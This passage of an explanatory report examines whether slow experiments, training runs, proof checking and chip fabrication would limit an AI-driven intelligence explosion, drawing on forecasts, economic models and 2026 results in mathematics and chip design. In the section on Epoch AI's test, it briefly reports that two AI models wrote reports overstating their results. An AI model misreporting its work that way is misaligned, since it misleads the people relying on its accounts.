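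Eth and Davidson describe two ways round this. The first is to improve a model without pretraining it again, through more post-training, better prompts or better software for using tools. They cite an analysis in which one such improvement often had the same effect in a particular area as using five times the training compute, and occasionally the same effect as using about 100 times. Chan and colleagues also mention this option but say it is unclear how far it can go. Ord expects such gains to run out soon.

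The second way is to make training runs shorter. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Companies also choose how long a run lasts by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early, and during an intelligence explosion a model that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

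Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the resulting delay. Suppose that, without retraining, AI software has to double in quality five times before research becomes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole loop, researchers must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its speed takes six doublings of software instead of five, a delay of about 20%. The delay is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to make research twice as fast, retraining raises the requirement to two.

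That estimate assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. Davidson also built a simple model of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. At the start, software doubles roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long capability takes to become infinite in the model, which represents the end of the explosion.

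| Software doublings needed to double the speed of research | No retraining | Initial training run of 30 days | Initial training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Long training runs roughly triple the length of the explosion but don't prevent it. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months, unless companies shorten their training runs beforehand or get large gains without retraining. The real delay could be longer, because he assumes that the company keeps training the same AI system and never has to start from scratch. Both estimates also depend on being able to spread training over enough chips to finish it quickly.

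Training runs of 100 days therefore seem hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion that takes weeks, but compatible with one that fits many years of progress into a year or two.

A single late training run might matter little. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve safety and security. He called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

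One likely reason for the gap between six weeks and three days is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. While a model is waiting to be trained, researchers can keep improving its training methods. The estimate is a forecast about one delay at one company, and it does not apply to a six-week wait in every round of the loop.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Fast experiments would not be enough for an explosion if each advance took much more work than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

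Economists summarise this balance as the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which misses useful work done in neighbouring fields.

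Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress would speed up. If software now doubles every 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, AI progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and training time.

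A fixed stock of chips could make an explosion less likely than these estimates suggest. They all come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from the chips. The required return might also be higher. Under Whitfill and Wu's formulas, if the elasticity between thought and computing power were exactly 1 and the two had equal weight, r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. Eth and Davidson reduced their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware, which leaves the threshold of 1 well inside the range.

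The true return may also be higher, because most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools. They also model progress as an increase in the number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Tasks that AI can't yet do also slow progress. Tadepalli's model requires AI to improve both in the range of tasks it can do and in its efficiency. He estimates the range from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more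 computing power.

Efficiency is the tighter constraint in his model, because its estimated return is barely above 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving now, and published estimates differ tenfold. Among the 20% of his simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, 85% produced an intelligence explosion, while none of the 20% with the slowest gains did.

Tadepalli warns against reading the overall figure of 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. His model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't settle the disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics.

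### What AI researchers can do so far

AI companies report rapid automation. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic also estimated how much of its research and development AI had automated, and its figure for August 2026 was 26%. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, rated how far AI had automated each one, and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic's own AI models supplied ratings.

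The figure is hard to use in a debate about slow experiments because it is weighted by staff time. An experiment that runs unattended for two weeks takes little staff time, so it barely counts. If AI did all the work that people now do, the figure would reach 100% even if experiments took as long as ever.

Faster progress in the models themselves would be a better sign. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier and said that AI tools were contributing. This suggests that long training runs and a limited supply of chips have not yet cancelled out the benefits of automation, though a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion.

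In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one humans had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but didn't fully solve the problem.

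Slow feedback probably does not explain the failure, because the models could try ideas and see the results. They seem to have lacked good ideas, or the judgement to recognise them. Quick experiments are therefore not sufficient, even in a field that has them. But the result may not hold for long, because it describes two models that their makers have already replaced.

### Lambert's objections and the slow corporations

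AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already making research much more productive. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will be closer to a straight line than to an explosion, because friction grows as companies add more AI agents and chips.

His first objection is that AI agents can quickly reduce a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he gave the example of a model called Tülu 3. While building it, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's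 mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, which no amount of optimising a single score would have produced.

If Lambert is right, AI research is slower to test than it looks. Quick tests exist, but what matters is whether people find the finished model better, and that may take weeks of use to discover. This delay would matter less to a company that only wants AI to be better at AI research, because it could directly check whether the new model's experiments succeed more often.

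Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He adds that company leaders are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of computing on their own. However, a competitor could choose to allow it.

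*Slow corporations* answers people who doubt that more and faster researchers would help much. Its thought experiment compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median at a leading company | A normal mixture | All like the 100 best in the world |
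| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, and so can do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Most readers would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, even with the same amount of computing. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's results in a tenth of its year or less. If losing so much time and talent makes research ten times slower, gaining even more of both should make it at least ten times faster, and the post's best guess is 20 times.

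It allows for some of Lambert's concerns. In its calculation, multiplying the workforce by 50 adds only about as much as tripling it would if no work were duplicated. Most of the gain comes from speed and quality.

The comparison may not be symmetrical. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water might hardly increase the harvest. The same could be true of AI companies if they already have about the right mixture of researchers and chips. The post replies that the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if extra thinking stopped helping at today's mixture. The commenter who stressed near-full-size experiments points out that these did not become more plentiful over that period.

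The thought experiment has a more basic limitation for slow experiments, because it addresses a shortage of chips but not the length of each trial. It leaves out any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from letting a computation run for years, and any difficulty SlowCorp would have in finishing one within a week. A three-month training run would feel like more than 12 years to researchers who think 50 times faster than people, and if each run depended on the one before, they would still get only four results per calendar year.

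## Mathematics, where no physical experiment is needed

A trial in mathematics is an attempt at a proof. It needs no laboratory, patients or three-month training run, and a computer can now check the result in seconds to about a day. If fast experimental feedback leads to fast progress in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

### How a computer checks a proof

A proof shows that a statement holds in every case. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example that two even numbers always have an even sum. Trying a few pairs suggests this is true but can't rule out an exception. The proof is that every even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number.

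Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and one error may invalidate everything after it. Until recently this made mathematics slow to check. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, referees spent years on his proof and still couldn't certify all of it. Anthropic estimates that it can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to be confident in it.

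Hales looked for a way to have a computer do the checking. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and a small core program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked. If any step doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof. Mathematicians have also built Mathlib, a shared library of checked theorems that they can use in new proofs.

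Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. A person has to read it to check that, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake here produces a theorem that is "true and off target". Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizing it typed "two whole numbers" instead of "two primes", Lean would accept a trivial proof.

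Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

### Training on proofs that pass

An automatic proof checker lets developers train an AI model on its own successful attempts without waiting for human judgement. Training makes the model more likely to produce steps like those in the correct proofs. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will produce about ten correct proofs to learn from in a thousand tries. At one success in a million, a thousand tries would probably produce none, so developers also need easier problems. AlphaProof learned this way, using Lean as the checker. It was part of the Google DeepMind system that performed at silver-medal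 level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a general rule: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
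- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just marked right or wrong.

Lean proofs lack the last of Wei's five properties because a proof either passes or fails, but Wei notes that developers can partly make up for this by averaging over many examples. He puts a new diet at the other extreme, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it takes years. If checking a proof takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the checker can test more than eight million attempts a day. Running 1,000 diet trials at once, each lasting a year, would give 1,000 results a year. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

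### The results of autumn 2026

AI has solved hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The table shows how quickly Lean versions followed four of the largest results.

| Result | Proof | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| The exponential time hypothesis is false | Found 16 October | 17 October |
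| The local smoothing conjecture is true | Found 18 October | 19 October |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | Lower bound published 24 November | Released with the paper |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Found 15 November | Released 20 November, certified 21 November |

The dates of the first two come from OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, which the Chinese news site IT之家 summarised in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). The exponential time hypothesis is about puzzles that involve deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with the number of values to choose. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption, which OpenAI's system proved false.

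OpenAI's model used a new auxiliary equation to prove the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, in every dimension. The conjecture implies that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time and focus much less sharply at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little space a thin pencil can sweep through while pointing in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025, after mathematicians had worked on it for five decades. Another mathematician called their work "once in a century" (Quanta Magazine, *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture*, 2025).

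Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers into a third, and AI models do it constantly. The textbook method takes about n³ operations for grids with n rows. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers had hoped for an exponent of 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. The November paper proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Markus Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean version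 covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also allows division.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. It limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He chose promising directions, and Claude developed much of the mathematics. By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end. On 20 November he released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Dozens of people compiled it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers, confirmed that it proved the right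 statement, and certified it on 21 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Was fast checking the cause?

These results fit the view that AI progresses fastest where a computer can check the answers. But human mathematicians have had Lean since 2013, and it brought them no comparable burst of discoveries. Fast checking could explain the autumn's discoveries only through its effect on the AI systems, either because they learned from millions of checked attempts or because they could discard bad ideas quickly while searching.

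Mathematics also gives AI centuries of written proofs to learn from, and solving a problem requires no new data from the world. These advantages seem to have helped in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which few people would have thought to apply. The mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed the result to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

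OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked its proof. General-purpose models also learn from automatically checked answers, so fast checking could still be a cause of its success. But AI can make a major discovery without a Lean certificate for that proof. OpenAI's October announcement also included a proof that certain theories of particle physics are mathematically consistent enough to exist. It had no Lean version, so a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross set out to examine it. The lack of an automatic checker delayed other people's confidence in this proof, but not its discovery.

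Money and effort matter too. In September, OpenAI used thousands of AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Columbia News) that AI companies have put extraordinary resources into proving theorems because they see it as a route to more general reasoning. Fast checking may have helped partly by attracting these resources to mathematics.

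A cleaner test would compare fields that have only one of these advantages. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Quick, clear results were enough, at least in a game with simple rules. History and philosophy have plenty of text but no agreed test of a good answer, so it is hard even to measure how fast AI is improving at them. The Go result is good evidence that fast checking matters a great deal, but mathematics has so many other advantages that AI's progress in it is probably faster than fast checking alone would produce.

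### When a correct proof is not the goal

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week.

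The declaration, published in full in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, explains that the solution to a famous problem had always been a sign of new methods, which mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified. People had to understand a great deal to find the solution, but with AI they can get the solution before they have that understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

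Later results support this. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen says that when he read an OpenAI proof in his own field, he found the crucial idea deep in the paper, with nothing to mark its importance, and that the Lean version gave him no understanding. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found that the matrix multiplication paper used a theorem of a kind their field had sought since the early 1970s. The theorem sets a minimum size for circuits that check a list for repeated entries. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*). The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

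Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can absorb.

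Whether mathematics is a fast or slow field therefore depends on the goal. A computer can verify a theorem in a day, but people may need months or years to understand what it means, and no program can measure their progress. An intelligence explosion may not require human understanding, since an AI system can use a verified theorem in its next proof without it. The declaration is more troubling for fields where AI might improve only on measurable proxies and make no progress toward the real goal.

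### What mathematics can reveal about slower fields

According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of a talk Wei gave at Stanford, he argued that there will be no single "fast takeoff" because AI's abilities improve at very different rates on different tasks.

This is a good argument against superintelligence arriving in every field at once. It is weaker against a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs rapid progress mainly in AI research. Results there are much easier to check than in nutrition, though few AI experiments finish in the few seconds Wei describes. Progress can also be very uneven across fields and still be fast. If AI mastered one field in a week and another in ten months, both would fit within an explosion that lasts a year.

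Skill at mathematics might carry over to AI research. Understanding AI says that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, but that nobody knows whether the skill transfers. The evidence is mixed. The general-purpose model that refuted Erdős suggests that broad reasoning ability can produce mathematical discoveries, but in Epoch AI's October test, two strong models recovered little of the gain from a training method invented by people. Even a mathematical result about AI's basic operations may not help. The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 doesn't make any chip faster, and it rules out the even faster methods researchers had hoped to find.

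The autumn results show that AI can produce ideas good enough to solve problems that defeated generations of experts. This removes one possible objection to rapid progress in fields with slow experiments, but it doesn't shorten the wait for experimental results. Jones's model already implied that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics enormously and drug development only modestly, so someone sceptical of rapid progress in slow fields could have expected all of the autumn results.

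Fast answers could also mislead people who work on physical problems. IT之家's *陶哲轩警告* reports that Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, raised this in a talk on 16 October. He said that people can check AI's answers formally in pure mathematics. But for power grids, drugs or chip designs, AI may find a solution that is perfect in the mathematical model but exploits something the model leaves out. Even if Lean certified every step of the calculation behind a new drug, a patient could still have a reaction that the equations left out.

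## Computer chips, which take months or years to make

Chip designers can test a new circuit in simulation, but they must wait months for the real chip. This delay matters more for an intelligence explosion than most experimental delays do, because chips are part of the self-improvement loop. Faster chips let an AI company run more AI researchers and experiments. Until they arrive, the company can only improve its software or buy more existing chips.

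### From first idea to finished chip

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an unusually well-documented example. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running trained AI models.

A chip starts with an architecture, a plan of what each part will do. Engineers then describe the circuits in code called RTL, simulate them to find mistakes, and turn the code into a physical layout. At "tape-out" they send the layout to a chip factory, or fab, which builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. When the first chips come back, engineers test them, write software for them and check that the fab can make them reliably in large numbers.

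Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out. OpenAI advertises nine months, which covers only the last part of that period, from the first RTL to tape-out. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts tape-out in late 2025. Accounts of the next step conflict. ServeTheHome describes a company timeline that has OpenAI's programming system Codex running in early 2026, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the first chips returned from the fab in May.

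In late August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that production checks were continuing and that deployment would begin by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) says that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. The table uses the May date for the first chips. The last row of the table is a general estimate from Forethought, because Jalapeño was made without waiting for a new factory.

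| Step | What takes the time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | Thought | About 7 months |
| RTL, simulation and layout | Thought and simulation | 9 months |
| Making the first chips | Physical waiting | About 6 months |
| Testing, software and production checks | Thought, simulation and physical tests | About 7 months |
| Volume production | Physical waiting | Late 2026 into 2027 |
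| Building a new factory | Physical waiting | Years |

The process took about 22 months from the first RTL to the planned deployment, with nine months of design before tape-out, then six months in the fab and seven months of testing. By Amdahl's law, AI that did the design instantly would make the process only 1.7 times faster. If AI also eliminated the testing, the six months in the fab would remain, and the process would be 3.7 times faster.

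### What AI has shortened

AI has helped design chips for years. In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a system that learned to arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that could take engineers months. Google later named it AlphaChip and used it for several generations of its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed that the system beat existing software.

AlphaChip did one well-defined step in chip design. Newer systems can write RTL code, run the standard design software, read the results and try again. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that people still choose the architecture and make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does.

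Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that designing a chip used to take 18 months to two years, compared with nine months for Jalapeño. If the 13 months after tape-out had stayed the same, the shorter design time would have made the whole process 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. Ho credited a very talented team as well as AI, so AI accounts for only part of that speedup.

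Some comparisons exaggerate the time saved. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares the nine months with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, but the nine months start with the first RTL, when the concept already existed. Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hires, which is between a third and just over half less than usual. OpenAI's June announcement also described nine months "from design to production", two months before the company reported that it was still checking the chip for production.

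AI does well at this stage because much of the work has fast experimental feedback. RTL is code, and existing software can check whether a rewritten circuit still behaves as it should and estimate its speed, size and power use. As with Lean in mathematics, the AI system can propose a design and leave the checking to a program it did not write. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports that the largest claimed gains are in writing and verifying RTL. Empyrean, a Chinese supplier, said its AI agent had also cut a layout task from four weeks to one.

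OpenAI has tested successive generations of its models on two small open-source processors. Each model had to make the processor execute more instructions per second, either by rewriting its RTL or by designing a new one from written requirements. A simulator checked that the outputs were correct, and other software estimated how fast the circuit could run. OpenAI scored 9,881 attempts this way. If each attempt had required a new chip, OpenAI would have waited months for results even if it ran all the attempts at once, and running them at once would have kept the models from learning from one attempt before making the next.

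OpenAI's models have also improved commercial designs. In Jalapeño, their changes shrank the circuits in two of the main computing units by about 13% and 10%, and the changes worked in the finished chips. On a leading AMD graphics chip, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, which OpenAI equates to about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

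Even with simulation, progress can be slow once engineers have found the easy improvements. Tom's Hardware reports that, in one project, AI took 18 days to gain another 0.9% on a set of heavily studied tests. Karandikar, a computer architecture researcher at Berkeley, saw the project as a first sign that language models can design new logic, but said people still guided it a great deal.

AI has also sped up work after chips are manufactured. In about 40 hours, OpenAI's models raised the performance of one important piece of software on Jalapeño from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit, according to Infobae. Such gains help an intelligence explosion because they get more computing out of existing chips.

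Better RTL doesn't shorten the time a fab takes to build a wafer's layers, and a revised chip has to go through the fab again. OpenAI has already revised its chip once, and Tom's Hardware says the new version delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first. AI designers could reduce the number of revisions by predicting more accurately how a chip will behave. They could also send several designs to the fab together, which would produce more designs per cycle but wouldn't shorten the cycle.

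### Why a slower loop can be the stronger one

Forethought estimates that the slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration by themselves. It puts the chance at about 50% for software (with a delay of about three months), 65% for chip design (many months), and 80% for chip production (years).

The delay in a feedback loop is separate from its strength. The delay determines how soon one improvement helps produce the next. The strength is the return to research, r, which has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

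Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts r at around 1 for software, possibly slightly higher. For chips, past data suggest that doubling all the inputs to research doubled the computing power per dollar about five times. The estimate then goes through several rough adjustments:

- Human thinking may be only 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to about 3.
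- Better chips also allow AI companies to train more capable researchers, which might raise it to about 6.
- The easiest improvements are disappearing, which lowers it to perhaps 4.

The authors reduce their estimate of r further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. For chip production, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

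Suppose the first software doubling takes four months and r is 0.8, slightly below Forethought's central estimate, while the first chip doubling takes two years and r is 4. Each software doubling then takes 19% longer than the last, and each chip doubling takes 41% less time. The table shows how long each loop takes if it runs alone.

| Number of doublings | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 24 months |
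| 2 | 9 months | 38 months |
| 4 | 21 months | 52 months |
| 6 | 39 months | 57 months |
| 8 | 63 months | 58 months |
| 10 | 98 months | 59 months |

The chip loop overtakes the software loop after almost five years. But the tenth chip doubling takes only a week, which no existing fab could manage. If every chip doubling took at least a year, ten would take about 11 years and the software loop would stay ahead. A strong loop with a long delay therefore overtakes a weak one only if the delay shrinks or each generation of chips brings a much larger improvement.

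The loops can also work together. Forethought adds their returns, so software at 0.8 and chips at 0.5 would jointly sustain acceleration even though neither could alone. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would already be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. If extra intelligence were of little use in research, for example because experiments were the limit, all three would be weaker.

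That qualification matters to anyone worried about slow experiments. The odds also cover only whether progress accelerates, and the delays are treated separately. An 80% chance that chip production accelerates is compatible with its first round taking several years.

### Adding up the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which feedback loops add together. Research in one sector can make research in others more productive, which is called technological feedback. For example, better chips can run more AI software researchers. There is also economic feedback, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

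With only hardware and software, and without the economic feedback, the condition is:

a_h/β_h + a_s/β_s > 1

Here a is the share of research in each sector that AI has automated, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The letters h and s stand for hardware and software. A β of 1 means that when the technology is twice as good, each further 1% improvement takes twice as much research. With a β of 0.2, it takes about 15% more.

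The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI's effective computing power, which is hardware performance multiplied by software efficiency. If AI does 20% of hardware research, this increase raises total hardware research effort by about 0.2%. Dividing by the β of 0.2 gives an eventual hardware improvement of 1%, equal to the initial gain. If the resulting hardware and software improvements together exceed 1%, each gain produces a larger one.

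Davidson and colleagues use a β of 0.2 for hardware and 1 for software, which correspond to returns of 5 and 1. The table shows the sum for different amounts of automation.

| Hardware research automated | Software research automated | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 17% | 17% | 0.85 + 0.17 = 1.02 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |

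So automating 20% of hardware research does as much as automating all software research. If both are automated equally, the threshold is one-sixth, or 16.7%, because each percentage point counts five times as much in hardware as in software.

The last row resembles the paper's main simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Calibrated to trends in AI progress, the simulation produces a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. The sum of 1.25 is only a rough guide to the simulation, because the simulation also includes the economic feedback.

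In a sum, a large term can compensate for a small one. Hardware research could remain 95% human and still push the total over the threshold, and software research could remain entirely human if AI took over enough of the work on hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim about fast experiments, in which one slow problem is enough to prevent an explosion.

The terms can be added because the model multiplies hardware by software to get effective computing power, so a tenfold gain in either has the same effect. If the two were complements instead, the slower one would matter more and more as the other improved. In the extreme case, effective computing power would depend only on whichever was scarcer, and each term would have to exceed 1 separately for growth to be explosive. Full automation of software research brings its term to exactly 1, so growth could be exponential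 but not explosive, however good chip research became, and the strong form would be right.

Current AI research differs from this extreme case because better algorithms let a company train an equally good model on fewer chips. Software can therefore replace hardware to a large extent. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it is unclear how far this remains true when researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models.

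Bottlenecks can also arise within one sector if its tasks, such as having ideas, writing code and judging results, are complements. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

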